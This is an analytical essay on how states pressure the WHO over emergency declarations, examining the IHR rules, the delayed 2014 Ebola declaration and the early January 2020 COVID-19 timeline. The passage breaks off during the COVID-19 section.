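# Political pressure on WHO emergency declarations and the independence of an alerting secretariat

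## How WHO declares an emergency and how states can press it

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. Among other tasks, it warns all states when an outbreak in one country may spread to others. Its formal alarm is the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), and its elected Director-General alone decides whether to declare one. A declaration can bring money and help, but it can also bring flight bans and lost trade to the country with the outbreak (the affected state), because other governments often close their borders regardless of WHO's advice. WHO depends on the affected state for most of its information about the outbreak, and on states in general for entry to their territory, money and the choice of its leader.

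Critics have long doubted that WHO can raise an alarm against a government's wishes. They point mainly to its declarations on Ebola in West Africa and COVID-19. WHO declared the Ebola emergency in August 2014, more than four months after the first reports from Guinea, and the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after its expert advisers had initially advised against it. The same doubt now applies to proposals for international warnings about dangerous AI systems, which cite WHO's rules as a model. The leading developers of such systems are in the United States and China, the two states best able to hurt an organisation that embarrasses them.

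### What counts as an emergency

The rules are in the International Health Regulations (IHR), which states rewrote in 2005 after the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a new and often fatal respiratory disease. The IHR bind almost every country and had 197 parties at the end of 2025. Once the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopts regulations of this kind, they take effect for every member that does not object by a deadline, so states did not have to ratify the IHR as they would an ordinary treaty.

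Under Article 1, a PHEIC is an extraordinary event that poses a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, and an event can qualify before the disease has crossed a border. Many outbreaks could meet these conditions, which leaves the Director-General wide discretion. For the same reason, it is rarely possible to tell from the text alone whether a declaration came late.

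For most of the IHR's life the PHEIC was the top of the scale. Looking back in February 2026 on its COVID-19 declaration, WHO called it the highest alarm that international law offered at the time. Amendments that states adopted in 2024, and that took effect on 19 September 2025, put a "pandemic emergency" above it. This is a PHEIC that arises from a communicable disease and meets four more conditions:

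1. It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It exceeds the capacity of those states' health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of causing it.
4. It requires rapid and equitable international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The Director-General declares a pandemic emergency by the same procedure as a PHEIC. Eleven states, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, rejected the 2024 amendments that created this new level, so its legal standing in those countries is uncertain. Seven of the eleven said their parliaments had to approve the amendments first.

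### From first report to declaration

A government must first assess health events on its territory using a decision instrument annexed to the IHR, which has four criteria: a serious impact on public health, an unusual or unexpected event, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If an event meets any two, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours and then keep sending the information it has, including case numbers and laboratory results. The 24 hours run from the government's assessment, not from the first patient, so a slow assessment delays the notification deadline.

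WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as newspapers, doctors or other governments, but it must first consult the affected state and try to obtain verification from it. The government then has 24 hours to send at least an acknowledgement and whatever public health information is available. WHO may keep its source confidential only where it can justify doing so, which gives little protection to a doctor who reports something a ministry wants to hide.

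WHO is also limited in what it may share. When a state officially notifies WHO of an event, WHO generally may not pass the information to other states until one of several conditions is met, such as the Director-General having declared a PHEIC, WHO having confirmed international spread, or control measures looking unlikely to work. Even then, WHO must consult the affected state first. It may give the information to the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account. The 2024 amendments loosened these limits slightly. If a government refuses WHO's offer to help assess the risk, and the risk is large enough, WHO now "should" share what it knows with other states. The marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows that the earlier wording was "may". WHO must still take the refusing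 government's views into account.

Under Article 12, a Director-General who considers that a PHEIC is occurring must consult the affected state about this preliminary view. If they agree, the Director-General asks the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, for advice on temporary recommendations. These recommendations accompany a declaration and give non-binding guidance on matters such as screening and travel. When the Director-General and the state agree, the declaration can precede the committee's meeting, as it did on 17 May 2026 for Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). If the Director-General and the state do not agree within 48 hours, the committee must also advise on whether the event is a PHEIC.

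So the affected state has a right to be heard but no veto. Formally, its disagreement can delay a declaration only by two days and a committee meeting. But the IHR set no deadline for the Director-General to form the preliminary view that starts the 48 hours. A Director-General who wanted to spare a government could therefore take longer to form that view without breaking any specific rule.

The Director-General picks the Emergency Committee from a roster of experts, to which every state may have one person added. The committee should include at least one expert nominated by the affected state. That state also presents its case to the committee, but it may not ask for a postponement to do so. The members deliberate in private and then issue a short summary. WHO's guidelines forbid them to request or receive instructions from any government. In a 2020 blog post, *WHO Declarations of Public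 Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*, the political scientist Roger Pielke questioned how realistic this ban is, since national governments employed at least half of the 19 members of the COVID-19 committee. His count doesn't show that anyone took instructions, but it does show that many members had an employer with an interest in the outcome, and they may have known what that employer wanted without being told.

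The Director-General then decides. Article 12 lists five things to consider: information from the affected state, the decision instrument, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and an assessment of the risks to health, of international spread and of interference with international traffic. The committee's advice is not binding, although up to 2025 a Director-General had gone against it only once.

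The mention of international traffic makes improper influence harder to identify. The five considerations include disruption to travel and trade, though not a government's embarrassment, and the text does not make clear whether this disruption counts for or against a declaration. In the decision instrument, a risk of trade restrictions is a reason to notify WHO. A Director-General might equally read it as a reason to hold off on declaring an emergency, because the declaration could itself set off the restrictions. A Director-General who hesitates for that reason may be serving the affected state or following the IHR's stated aim of avoiding unnecessary interference with traffic.

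### What WHO cannot do

WHO has no right to enter a country without its consent. The IHR oblige WHO to offer collaboration once it learns of a possible PHEIC, and it can offer to send a team, but the team travels only if the government accepts. Inside the country, the team depends on its hosts for access to hospitals, records and samples.

WHO also has no means of enforcement. The IHR define its recommendations as advice. A state that goes further than WHO recommends and closes its border must give WHO its reasons, and WHO may ask it to reconsider. The IHR contain no penalty for a government that conceals an outbreak. A dispute between WHO and a state goes to the World Health Assembly, where the other member states sit, and a dispute between states goes to arbitration only if they have consented to it. The 2024 amendments created a committee on implementation but require it to work in a "non-adversarial,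 non-punitive" manner.

This leaves WHO with only publicity to use against an uncooperative government. Publicity may make that government less willing to share data, which WHO will want the following week and during the next outbreak.

### The rules on staff, leader and money

Article 37 of WHO's Constitution forbids the Director-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. Member states also undertake to respect the international character of the secretariat (WHO's permanent staff, as distinct from its members) and not to try to influence it. The article sets no penalty for breaking these rules.

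Member states nevertheless choose the Director-General, who serves five years and may be re-appointed once. The second term of the incumbent, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, ends on 15 August 2027 (WHO, 2026). Governments propose candidates, WHO's smaller Executive Board nominates up to three, and the Assembly appoints one. The Assembly votes by secret ballot so that states can choose freely, according to WHO's *Frequently asked questions*. Seven people are competing for the next term, according to Yeni Şafak's *Seven candidates nominated for WHO director-general*. Knowledge Ecology International's *WHO Director-General elections* (2026) lists the states that proposed them: Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Belgium, Spain, Indonesia, China and Botswana.

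The secret ballot protects governments from one another when they vote for Director-General. It does less to protect an incumbent seeking a second term, who must keep a majority of governments content without knowing which are wavering. A Director-General in a second term no longer has that motive, which allows a rough check on the two disputed declarations. Margaret Chan was in her second and last term in 2014, so a wish for re-appointment cannot explain the delay over Ebola. Tedros was in his first term in January 2020, so the same check cannot rule out that motive for him.

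WHO's money comes in two forms. Assessed contributions are membership dues, which the Assembly sets by a formula that reflects each country's wealth and population. Voluntary contributions are whatever a government, foundation or other donor decides to give, often for a purpose that the donor names. In recent budgets dues have supplied less than a fifth of the total. Member states agreed in 2022 to raise them in steps, with the aim that they should cover half of the base budget by 2030–31. (The base budget pays for WHO's regular programmes and leaves out emergency appeals.)

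That reform now faces a much larger loss of funding. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States, long WHO's largest state donor, to leave the organisation. Health Policy Watch's *Want to Become the Next WHO Director-General?* reported a resulting funding gap of $1 billion as of that November. Its *Indonesian Health Minister Budi Sadikin Becomes Fourth Candidate to Run for WHO Director-General* reported that the base budget for 2026–27 is $4.2 billion, over $1.1 billion less than WHO first proposed, and was still $300 million short in May 2026.

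### Four channels of pressure

These arrangements give states four ways to press WHO. They differ mainly in who can use them.

Any affected state, however poor, can press WHO by delaying or withholding information and access. A government can send case numbers late, hold back samples, or leave a visa request unanswered, and blame any of this on overwork. WHO's staff know this and have reason to stay on good terms with the health ministry. Sometimes the reason is a good one, because if a public rebuke would end the flow of data, keeping quiet may leave the world better informed, at least for a while. This pressure is hard to judge from outside, since an official protecting a source of data will often act the same way as one who is afraid of a minister.

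Only large donors can use funding to press WHO. They can cut or delay a voluntary contribution without breaching any obligation, and can attach conditions to the next one. Because dues cover so little of WHO's budget, the staff who run a programme may depend on a handful of governments for their salaries. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the countries at the centre of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, did not have this leverage.

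Many states can press WHO together through the election of its Director-General, because each member has one vote in the Assembly and small countries can combine theirs. This kind of pressure also overlaps with pressure through funding. When Germany was considering a candidate for 2027 while cutting its aid budget, Health Policy Watch's *WHO Opens Nominations for Next Director General* quoted an unnamed WHO source as saying that a country reducing its global health funding could not "claim the top seat". That is one person's opinion, but it suggests that people around WHO see a link between a country's funding and its claim to the post.

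Lastly, a head of government can press WHO by publicly denouncing it, demanding an inquiry, or leaving. A small country that left would mostly harm itself, but when the United States leaves, WHO has to cut programmes and posts, and every other member can see the effect.

States can use these channels to push WHO to raise an alarm as well as to stay silent. Governments that fear an imported disease may press for an earlier alarm, and a large donor may attack WHO for having been too gentle with another country. A Director-General can face both kinds of pressure over the same outbreak.

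### Independence on paper and in fact

WHO's rules protect it well from political pressure. The Constitution bans instructions from states, the Director-General alone decides whether to declare an emergency, and the affected state can neither veto a declaration nor postpone the committee's meeting. This is formal independence, meaning freedom from state instruction under an organisation's rules. An alerting body, meaning any international organisation tasked with warning all states of a danger that arises in one of them, has actual independence if its decisions are the same as they would have been without pressure from states. Formal independence can be checked by reading the rules, but establishing actual independence requires comparing the body's decisions with hypothetical ones made without that pressure.

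Cases are hardest to compare when nobody made a threat. An explicit threat, such as a minister's warning that a declaration will end cooperation, leaves letters, cables or witnesses. But officials who expect a bad reaction may soften or delay a warning before any government asks them to, and this often leaves no trace unless someone wrote down the reasons for waiting. Here, deference means softening, delaying or withholding a warning because of how a state would react, whether or not anyone made a threat. Retaliation means punishment after the fact, through money, access, office or membership. It matters partly because one visible case may influence people who have not yet been punished and make further threats unnecessary.

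WHO may have deferred to a government even if there is no record of a threat, because a fully deferential secretariat would never need threatening. A late declaration is not proof of deference, since poor data, honest disagreement among experts or misjudgement could cause the same delay. Documents from the time in which officials gave a government's likely reaction as a reason to wait would be stronger evidence.

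## The 2014 Ebola delay in WHO's internal documents and the reviews

Outsiders can read some of what WHO officials wrote to each other while they were deciding whether to raise the alarm about the West African Ebola epidemic. The Associated Press (AP) obtained internal emails and memos, which its reporters Cheng and Satter (2015) quoted at length in *Emails*. AP also posted six of the documents online, according to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The reporters chose which passages to quote, and WHO's other papers from those months might support a different account. But the officials wrote before they knew how the epidemic would turn out, so hindsight cannot have affected the reasons they gave.

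### From the first memo to the declaration

Ebola began spreading among people in Guinea in December 2013, but weak surveillance hid it until March 2014. A laboratory in Lyon identified the virus on 22 March, and WHO announced the outbreak the next day in two sentences on its website. On 24 March, officials in Geneva held an urgent teleconference with WHO's Africa office about 111 suspected cases and 79 deaths. They recommended a "grade 2" response on the internal scale WHO uses to allocate its resources. The historian Honigsbaum (2017) points out in *Between Securitisation and Neglect* that this grade allowed headquarters to send more help without alarming Guinea's trading partners, because it signalled only moderate consequences for public health.

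On 25 March the director of the Africa office received a memo that listed the reasons for concern. The virus was new to Guinea, it was killing health workers, people were starting to panic, and there were already reports of cases across the border in Liberia and Sierra Leone. Sylvie Briand, who headed WHO's department for pandemic and epidemic diseases, later told AP that cases in Conakry, Guinea's capital, had worried her and her colleagues from the start. WHO was calmer in public. Its spokesman Gregory Hartl told reporters in early April that the outbreak "isn't different from previous outbreaks", and asked on Twitter whether people wanted to disrupt a region's economic life over 130 suspected and confirmed cases.

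In mid-April, Jean-Bosco Ndihokubwayo, an Ebola expert in WHO's Africa office, wrote to Geneva that many health workers at Conakry's Donka Hospital had been exposed to the virus. He called the known cases "the tip of an iceberg", asked for half a dozen experienced responders, and put "WE NEED SUPPORT" in the subject line. Stella Chungong, another WHO official, warned in an email that the agency needed to change course drastically. WHO sent Pierre Formenty, one of its leading Ebola specialists. His teams found patients all over Conakry with no known link to other cases, and he concluded that part of the epidemic was hidden.

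The official figures then improved, but many people were hiding their illness from foreign medical teams. Guinea recorded no more than 50 new cases in any week of May, and by the end of that month Liberia had reported none since 9 April. A WHO-coordinated international network of outbreak experts had some 65 foreign specialists in Guinea in mid-April but wound down its mission a month later. The virus was already spreading in Sierra Leone, where doctors recognised the first case on 24 May.

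By early June the epidemic had passed the largest earlier outbreak, which infected 425 people in Uganda in 2000. At a meeting in Geneva on 2 June the WHO scientist Stéphane Hugonnet warned that the agency was "overwhelmed with outbreaks". Two days later his colleague Lucien Manga wrote to Briand that senior staff in Africa had proposed declaring an international emergency, and asked for her advice. Briand replied that a declaration would not help to fight the epidemic at that stage. It would oblige WHO to issue recommendations, and these might hurt the country without helping public health. "I see using the IHR as a last resort," she wrote, and she suggested other diplomatic means for the time being. (AP dates her reply to 5 June, Honigsbaum to 4 June.)

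On 10 June, Briand, her superior Keiji Fukuda and others sent a memo to Margaret Chan, the Director-General. They noted that cases might soon appear in Mali, Ivory Coast and Guinea-Bissau. But they wrote that declaring an emergency, or even convening the Emergency Committee to discuss one, "could be seen as a hostile act" and might hamper WHO's collaboration with the affected countries. They thought WHO had to treat the outbreak as a "sub-regional public health issue".

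Chan did not convene the committee for another eight weeks. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) activated its emergency operations centre on 9 July. On 20 July Patrick Sawyer, a visibly ill Liberian-American lawyer, landed in Lagos, one of Africa's most populous cities, where he infected 19 people and died five days later. By the last week of July the three countries at the centre of the epidemic together were recording more than 250 cases a week. On 30 July Joanne Liu, the international president of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders), met Chan in Geneva. By her own account, Liu told Chan that Chan had the authority to declare an emergency and needed to "step up to the plate".

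According to WHO, the committee met by teleconference on 6 and 7 August, and Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Nigeria took part in its information session. Its members agreed unanimously that the outbreak was a PHEIC. Chan declared the emergency on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died.

### The reasons for waiting

These papers contain both political and non-political reasons, sometimes in the same message. The table separates what officials wrote before the declaration from what they or WHO later said in its defence.

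| Reason for waiting | Before the declaration | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anger of the affected states | Memo to Chan, 10 June: a declaration or a committee meeting "could be seen as a hostile act" | WHO, March 2015: political considerations played no role |
| Economic harm, including to mining | Briand, June: recommendations could hurt the country | Briand, March 2015: for developing countries a declaration is "sort of a death warrant" |
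| Pilgrimage to Mecca in October | AP's summary of the documents: Saudi Arabia might restrict travel further | No defence on this point |
| A declaration would not help | Briand, June: it would not help to fight the epidemic "at this stage" | Bruce Aylward, WHO's Ebola chief, March 2015: it would have been no magic bullet |
| Overstretched agency | Hugonnet, 2 June: "overwhelmed with outbreaks" | WHO: polio, MERS and humanitarian crises competed for its attention |
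| Poor information from the field | WHO documents: Guinea shared only confirmed cases and deaths | WHO's internal draft, October 2014: staff lacked information |
| Spread within one region only | Memo to Chan, 10 June: a "sub-regional public health issue" | WHO's talking points, March 2015: no sign of wider risk until July |

The evidence that mining and the pilgrimage were among WHO's reasons for holding back is weaker than AP's summary suggests. In the passage on mining that Cheng and Satter quote, Formenty was explaining Guinea's conduct rather than WHO's. He believed Guinean officials reported only confirmed cases to "minimize artificially" the outbreak and reassure foreigners in the mining industry. A Guinean government spokesman told AP that officials had never tried to hide the outbreak's scope. The reporters explain that Saudi travel restrictions could have become a political liability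 for the government of Guinea, an overwhelmingly Muslim country, but they quote no WHO official about the pilgrimage. The evidence that WHO officials feared angering the affected states is much stronger, because Chan's senior advisers raised that risk in writing to her as a drawback of even calling a meeting.

WHO was overstretched. Chan had declared an emergency over polio in May, the respiratory disease MERS had killed 204 people by early June, and WHO's outbreak department had shrunk by about a fifth in 2013. This helps explain why so many of the managers WHO sent to Conakry knew little about Ebola. It is a weaker explanation for why officials argued against a declaration, which requires little of WHO beyond a committee meeting and is supposed to bring in help from others. WHO described such an alert in one of its documents as a step that "mobilizes foreign aid and action".

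Poor information is a stronger explanation, at least for the spring. The Associated Press' *UN document admits WHO badly fumbled response to Ebola*, from October 2014, describes an internal draft in which WHO blamed a lack of information and incompetent staff, and admitted that nearly everyone had missed "some fairly plain writing on the wall". Honigsbaum argues that specialists had also come to see Ebola as a minor, self-limiting disease. Some two dozen earlier outbreaks had caused about 2,200 infections in all. David Heymann, who had worked on several of them, told a meeting in London in May 2014 that the virus was too virulent to sustain its transmission. Pierre Rollin, a CDC specialist, returned from Conakry the same month convinced that cases had peaked. Neither man worked for WHO at the time, so WHO's relations with Guinea cannot explain their optimism.

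Honigsbaum also contrasts Ebola with polio. The polio emergency concerned countries such as Pakistan, Somalia and Syria, several of them poor or at war, so Chan was evidently willing to declare an emergency over outbreaks in weak states. Honigsbaum suggests the difference is that polio's spread threatened an eradication campaign in which WHO had invested for decades, while Ebola threatened no such programme.

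Kamradt-Scott's *What Went Wrong?* (2017) likewise traces WHO's mistakes between the 2009 influenza pandemic and Ebola to structural, cultural, political and epidemiological factors. Honigsbaum reports that Kamradt-Scott has also argued that it is unfair to fault WHO for failing to mount a larger technical response. In earlier Ebola outbreaks, WHO had sent two to five experts on average, and its main task had always been to coordinate. This is a fair defence of WHO's field operation, but not of the late declaration, since alerting other states is part of coordinating them.

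Misjudgement can therefore explain much of the ten weeks between the memo of 25 March and the proposal from Africa on 4 June, but less of the nine weeks after that. By 10 June Chan's advisers knew that their own senior staff in Africa wanted a declaration, and they expected the virus might reach three more countries. They still argued against one, partly because of how governments would react, and this is deference even if no government had asked for it. It is less certain that this deference decided the matter, because Briand also believed that a declaration would do no good and might have advised against it anyway. The extracts also do not contain Chan's own reasons. She declined AP's requests for an interview, and in public she said that the first sign of a possible global emergency was Sawyer's flight to Nigeria in late July.

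### WHO's defence

On 23 March 2015, three days after AP's story, WHO spokeswoman Margaret Harris said that "political considerations did not play a role" and that people had misinterpreted the leaked documents. She did not respond to questions about how to interpret them (Cheng and Satter, 2015, *WHO denies politics swayed Ebola emergency declaration*).

The phrase "hostile act" is hard to read innocently, and Briand had already told AP that postponing the alert made sense because an alert could have had catastrophic economic consequences. WHO could have argued more narrowly that its officials were weighing the disruption to trade that the IHR mention, but that would not justify weighing a government's anger. The most defensible reason to worry about that anger was the risk of losing data. WHO had sent Briand to persuade the Guineans to be more open, and their government had publicly criticised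 WHO for publishing figures that conflicted with its own. WHO officials wrote to Chan that the Guinean authorities saw the discrepancy "as a threat to their credibility". In an open quarrel, WHO might have lost what information it had. That is a public health reason for caution, but if WHO acted on it, it would still be deferring to the government.

WHO also defended its timing on technical grounds. It argued in its talking points that people crossed the borders between Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone so freely that spread among the three did not show a danger to other countries. WHO needed to see whether countries with less cross-border traffic were at risk, and Harris said this became clear only when Sawyer reached Nigeria. The phrase "sub-regional public health issue" in the June memo suggests that WHO did not invent this argument afterwards. The argument is legally weak, however, because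 a PHEIC requires only a risk to other states through international spread, and three states already had the disease. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* says the legal conditions were met in March. Christopher Stokes, the general director of MSF, called WHO's reasoning "a very strange argument". Chan also did not declare an emergency until 19 days after Sawyer's arrival had met WHO's own test.

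Chan defended herself by saying she had followed protocol in leaving the response to the Africa office, according to The Hastings Center's *World Health Organization Reform*. That defence is hard to reconcile with the early June emails, in which senior staff in Africa proposed the declaration and a director in Geneva argued against it.

### Whether an earlier alarm would have helped

Aylward told AP that one would expect a declaration to make the world send people and money, but that people instead concluded something dangerous was happening and restricted travel. In another version of the AP story, Global News' *Emails*, he added that the overall response "slowed down" after the declaration, and that it was very difficult to say what an earlier one would have done. Matthieu Kamwa, a former WHO doctor, found this contradictory and asked why WHO declares emergencies at all if they don't work.

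Aylward was right about the restrictions. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO commissioned, found that more than 40 countries interfered with travel and trade beyond what WHO had recommended. As a result, the affected countries struggled to receive the personnel and supplies they needed. The fear of economic damage that Briand expressed in June was therefore reasonable, though one can still dispute the conclusion she drew from it.

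But governments also offered help. President Obama promised up to 3,000 troops and more than a dozen 100-bed field hospitals. Britain and France pledged clinics, China sent a laboratory team of 59, and Cuba sent more than 400 health workers. AP presented this aid as a result of the declaration, although the timing leaves room for doubt. Obama made his pledge in mid-September, about five weeks after Chan's announcement, and the UN set up a special Ebola mission in the same month. *Coincident polio and Ebola crises expose similar fault lines in the current global health regime* attributes the mobilisation to a realisation that the epidemic could easily spread beyond Africa and threaten international security. Kevin De Cock, who led the CDC's mission in Liberia, gave Honigsbaum a similar explanation. He thought perceptions had changed because of the evacuation of two infected American missionaries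 to Atlanta in August and the discovery of a case in Dallas in late September.

A later AP investigation found that WHO and others struggled to organise a decisive response even after the emergency declaration, according to a summary by KFF, an American health policy organisation.

*WHO is responsible for the failure on Ebola?*, a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, blames the late alarm for the fact that donors' money began to pick up only in mid-September, five weeks after the declaration. If donors need about five weeks to respond, a declaration in early June might have moved them by mid-July, before the steep rise in cases. But if they responded only because they felt threatened themselves, a declaration in June might have brought border closures and little else. The evidence from 2014 is not enough to settle this. Aylward's doubt is reasonable, but it bears more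 on the value of a declaration than on WHO's independence, because officials can be right that a warning would achieve little and still have withheld it to spare a government.

### What the panels found

WHO's Executive Board asked for an outside assessment at a special session in January 2015, and that March Chan, whose own decision was in dispute, appointed the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel. Barbara Stocking, a former head of the charity Oxfam in Britain, led the six-member panel, which included Jean-Jacques Muyembe-Tamfum, a Congolese scientist with long experience of Ebola, and Faisal Shuaib, who ran Nigeria's Ebola operations centre. WHO's Evaluation Office supported their work, according to the UN Evaluation Group. The panel studied earlier reports, met senior WHO staff, governments and aid organisations, and visited the three worst-affected countries and WHO's Africa office. Stocking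 said they had treated the review as "a learning exercise" and had not set out to blame anyone, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report slams WHO for slow Ebola response*.

The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel's final report, in July 2015, nevertheless found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in the declaration. It said that such a decision required independence and courage from the Director-General and the secretariat, and that both had been absent in the early months. Among the causes it listed "concerns about challenging governments" and worries about the economies of the affected countries, which it called understandable. It also named poor data, initial denial by some national authorities, and the criticism WHO had received for declaring an emergency over influenza in 2009. The panel saw a hope within WHO that good diplomacy could manage the crisis, which closely resembles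 Briand's preference for "other diplomatic means".

A panel that Chan had appointed therefore contradicted WHO's denial that politics had played a part. Its members had access to WHO's staff, so their finding adds to the evidence in the leaked documents. The finding is not fully independent of those documents, because the panel began work in the same month that AP published its extracts, and its members could have read them.

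The panel did not say how much each cause mattered. In its first report, in May 2015, it found it "unclear" why the warnings of May to July 2014 had failed, Medical Xpress (2015) reported. By July 2015 it had suggested that either the warnings from experienced staff had not reached WHO's senior leaders or the leaders had not recognised their significance. The first explanation is hard to accept for the summer, because the memo of 10 June was addressed to Chan and included a warning that the virus might spread to three more countries.

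The panel complained that the Director-General could only declare an emergency or not declare one, and it proposed an intermediate level of alert. In *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations*, the global health scholar Fidler (2015) replied that Chan could have drawn attention to Ebola simply by convening the Emergency Committee. By July 2015 she had convened it nine times over MERS without declaring a PHEIC. Fidler noted that the panel never explained why she had not done the same for Ebola before August 2014. The June memo offers at least a partial explanation, because her advisers had told her that the affected countries might resent even a meeting.

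A second panel, organised by the Harvard Global Health Institute and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, published its findings in *The Lancet* later in 2015. Chan did not appoint it, though at least one member already had a harsh opinion of WHO. Kelley Lee, the author of a book on WHO, had told AP in March that its reforms amounted to reshuffling the deck chairs on a sinking ship. The Week's *Ebola crisis* reported that the Harvard institute's director, Ashish Jha, called the delay in sounding the alarm WHO's "most egregious failure" and said that it did enormous harm. According to Honigsbaum, the panel concluded that governance within WHO and the responsibilities of member states were unclear, and it did not blame any one person. It proposed ten reforms.

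Two more international panels reviewed the response. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that all four concluded that WHO's slowness was a significant reason the outbreak escaped control. Their agreement makes the delay hard to dispute. The emails and the Interim Assessment Panel's list of causes are more informative about the motives behind it.

### Restraint towards weak governments

Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone were among the poorest countries in West Africa. They could not have damaged WHO's budget, and Chan, in her last term, did not need their votes. But they controlled information and access, and the June memo explicitly mentioned the risk to collaboration. None of the passages that AP quoted contains a threat from any of the three governments, though Guinea's complaint about WHO's figures comes closest. Officials in Geneva seem to have adjusted their advice on their own because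 they expected a bad reaction.

WHO may have been in the habit of deferring to governments. Oyewale Tomori, a former WHO employee who sat on the Ebola Emergency Committee, told AP that the organisation tended to reward staff who deferred to local authorities. Marc Poncin, who led MSF's mission in Guinea, complained that WHO officials kept contradicting his group's warnings, which pleased a government that "didn't want to frighten investors". MSF was quarrelling with WHO at the time, so Poncin was not a neutral witness, but the Interim Assessment Panel also judged that WHO's culture was ill suited to challenging its member states.

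Honigsbaum writes that Chan finally bowed to pressure from MSF and the CDC, an agency of the US government. The only powerful state whose role is visible therefore pressed WHO to raise the alarm, so the case is not evidence that a great power can silence WHO. Officials who hesitated to offend Guinea might hesitate far more before offending the United States or China, but only some of their reasons would still apply. Briand feared that an alarm would ruin poor countries, and a rich country could survive closed borders more easily. Officials would still fear losing a government's cooperation, and with a major donor they would also have to fear for WHO's budget.

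## January 2020 in recordings, testimony and the inquiries

COVID-19 appeared in China, so in January 2020 WHO was dealing with a government that could hurt it far more than Guinea's could. Outsiders know less about WHO's reasoning that month than in 2014, because nobody has published a memo in which advisers argued for or against a declaration. The evidence is leaked recordings of staff meetings, interviews with diplomats and health officials (many of them anonymous), the Emergency Committee's public statements, and official inquiries whose sponsors had an interest in the findings.

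### From the Wuhan cluster to the declaration

WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019 by three routes, none of them a notification from Beijing. *COVID-19* (May 2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's final report on a review requested by WHO's member states, describes all three. A Chinese business publication had reported on an urgent notice from Wuhan's health commission to local hospitals about a pneumonia of unknown cause. Taiwan's disease control agency saw the coverage and emailed WHO for more information. WHO's monitoring system picked up a machine translation of the article on ProMED, a website that collects outbreak reports. That afternoon the Wuhan commission published a bulletin on 27 cases, and WHO's office in China spotted it.

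China later claimed that it had itself notified WHO on 31 December. According to a report by Republican staff of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020), China temporarily retracted this claim and WHO issued an updated timeline after the staff published interim findings.

WHO's regional office asked China for more information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January. China supplied initial details of 44 cases the same day. On 5 January, WHO alerted all governments through its confidential channel and published its first notice about the cluster. The Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) reports that WHO also said, based on preliminary information from China, that there was no evidence of significant transmission between people.

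Chinese laboratories had identified the virus by then, but the government was withholding the result. By AP's account, the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the genome by 2 January, the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention by 3 January, and a third state laboratory by 5 January. On 3 January the National Health Commission, China's health ministry, issued a confidential notice ordering laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, and forbidding them to publish without permission. The genome became public on 11 January only because a Shanghai team led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen posted it on a website for specialists. The next day the authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory, and the state laboratories published their own sequences.

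AP attributes the delay to tight control of information and competition among scientists to publish first. Some scientists thought the delay was reasonable, because early work on an unknown pathogen is prone to error, as when Chinese researchers initially blamed SARS on chlamydia in 2003. But the delay also held up proof that the virus had left China. Thai airport officers stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan on 8 January, and a university team had part of the virus's sequence a day later but nothing to compare it with until Zhang published. WHO announced the Thai case on 13 January.

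The Chinese authorities were more alarmed in private than in public. A chronology from Oxford University Press (2024) records that the Chinese CDC raised its emergency level on 6 January without announcing it. The next day Xi Jinping, China's leader, issued instructions on the outbreak that remain secret. On 14 January China's top health official said in a confidential teleconference that the country should prepare for a pandemic, while officials still said publicly that sustained transmission between people was unlikely.

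WHO's own message wavered at about the same time. Maria Van Kerkhove, an American epidemiologist at WHO, told reporters that limited transmission between people was possible. Hours later, WHO tweeted that Chinese investigations had found "no clear evidence" of it.

A small WHO team reached Wuhan on 20 January, almost three weeks after the first alert, and stayed for two days. Its hosts described infections among more than a dozen doctors and nurses but did not provide the records needed to trace who had infected whom. Also on 20 January, Zhong Nanshan, who led a Chinese expert team, publicly confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. On 21 January, WHO said there was "at least some human-to-human transmission", according to Channels TV's *Ten Key Moments In WHO's COVID-19 Response* (2021).

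Tedros convened the Emergency Committee on 22 January. Its members disagreed, and he asked them to meet again the next day because China had just announced that it was sealing off Wuhan. They disagreed again, and Tedros did not declare a PHEIC. He told reporters that the outbreak was an emergency in China but not yet a global one, as Scoop's *Coronavirus* (2020) reported.

On 28 January Tedros met Xi in Beijing, and China agreed to accept an international team of experts. On 30 January the committee met again and recommended a declaration, which he made the same day. China had reported 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths. The Independent Panel counted 98 cases in 18 countries outside China, while the committee's statement gives 83, also in 18 countries.

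The committee advised against travel restrictions. A day later President Trump barred most foreigners who had recently been in mainland China from entering the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China* (2020). China had economic reasons to dislike a declaration, much as Guinea had.

### Private complaints and public praise

AP obtained recordings of WHO's internal meetings from January 2020 that show officials struggling to get data from China while WHO publicly thanked the country. Van Kerkhove told colleagues in the week of 6 January that they were working with "very minimal information", too little for proper planning. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said the authorities were giving WHO news 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. After *The Wall Street Journal* revealed on 8 January that scientists had found a new coronavirus,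 Tom Grein, who managed WHO's response to acute events, said the agency looked "doubly, incredibly stupid".

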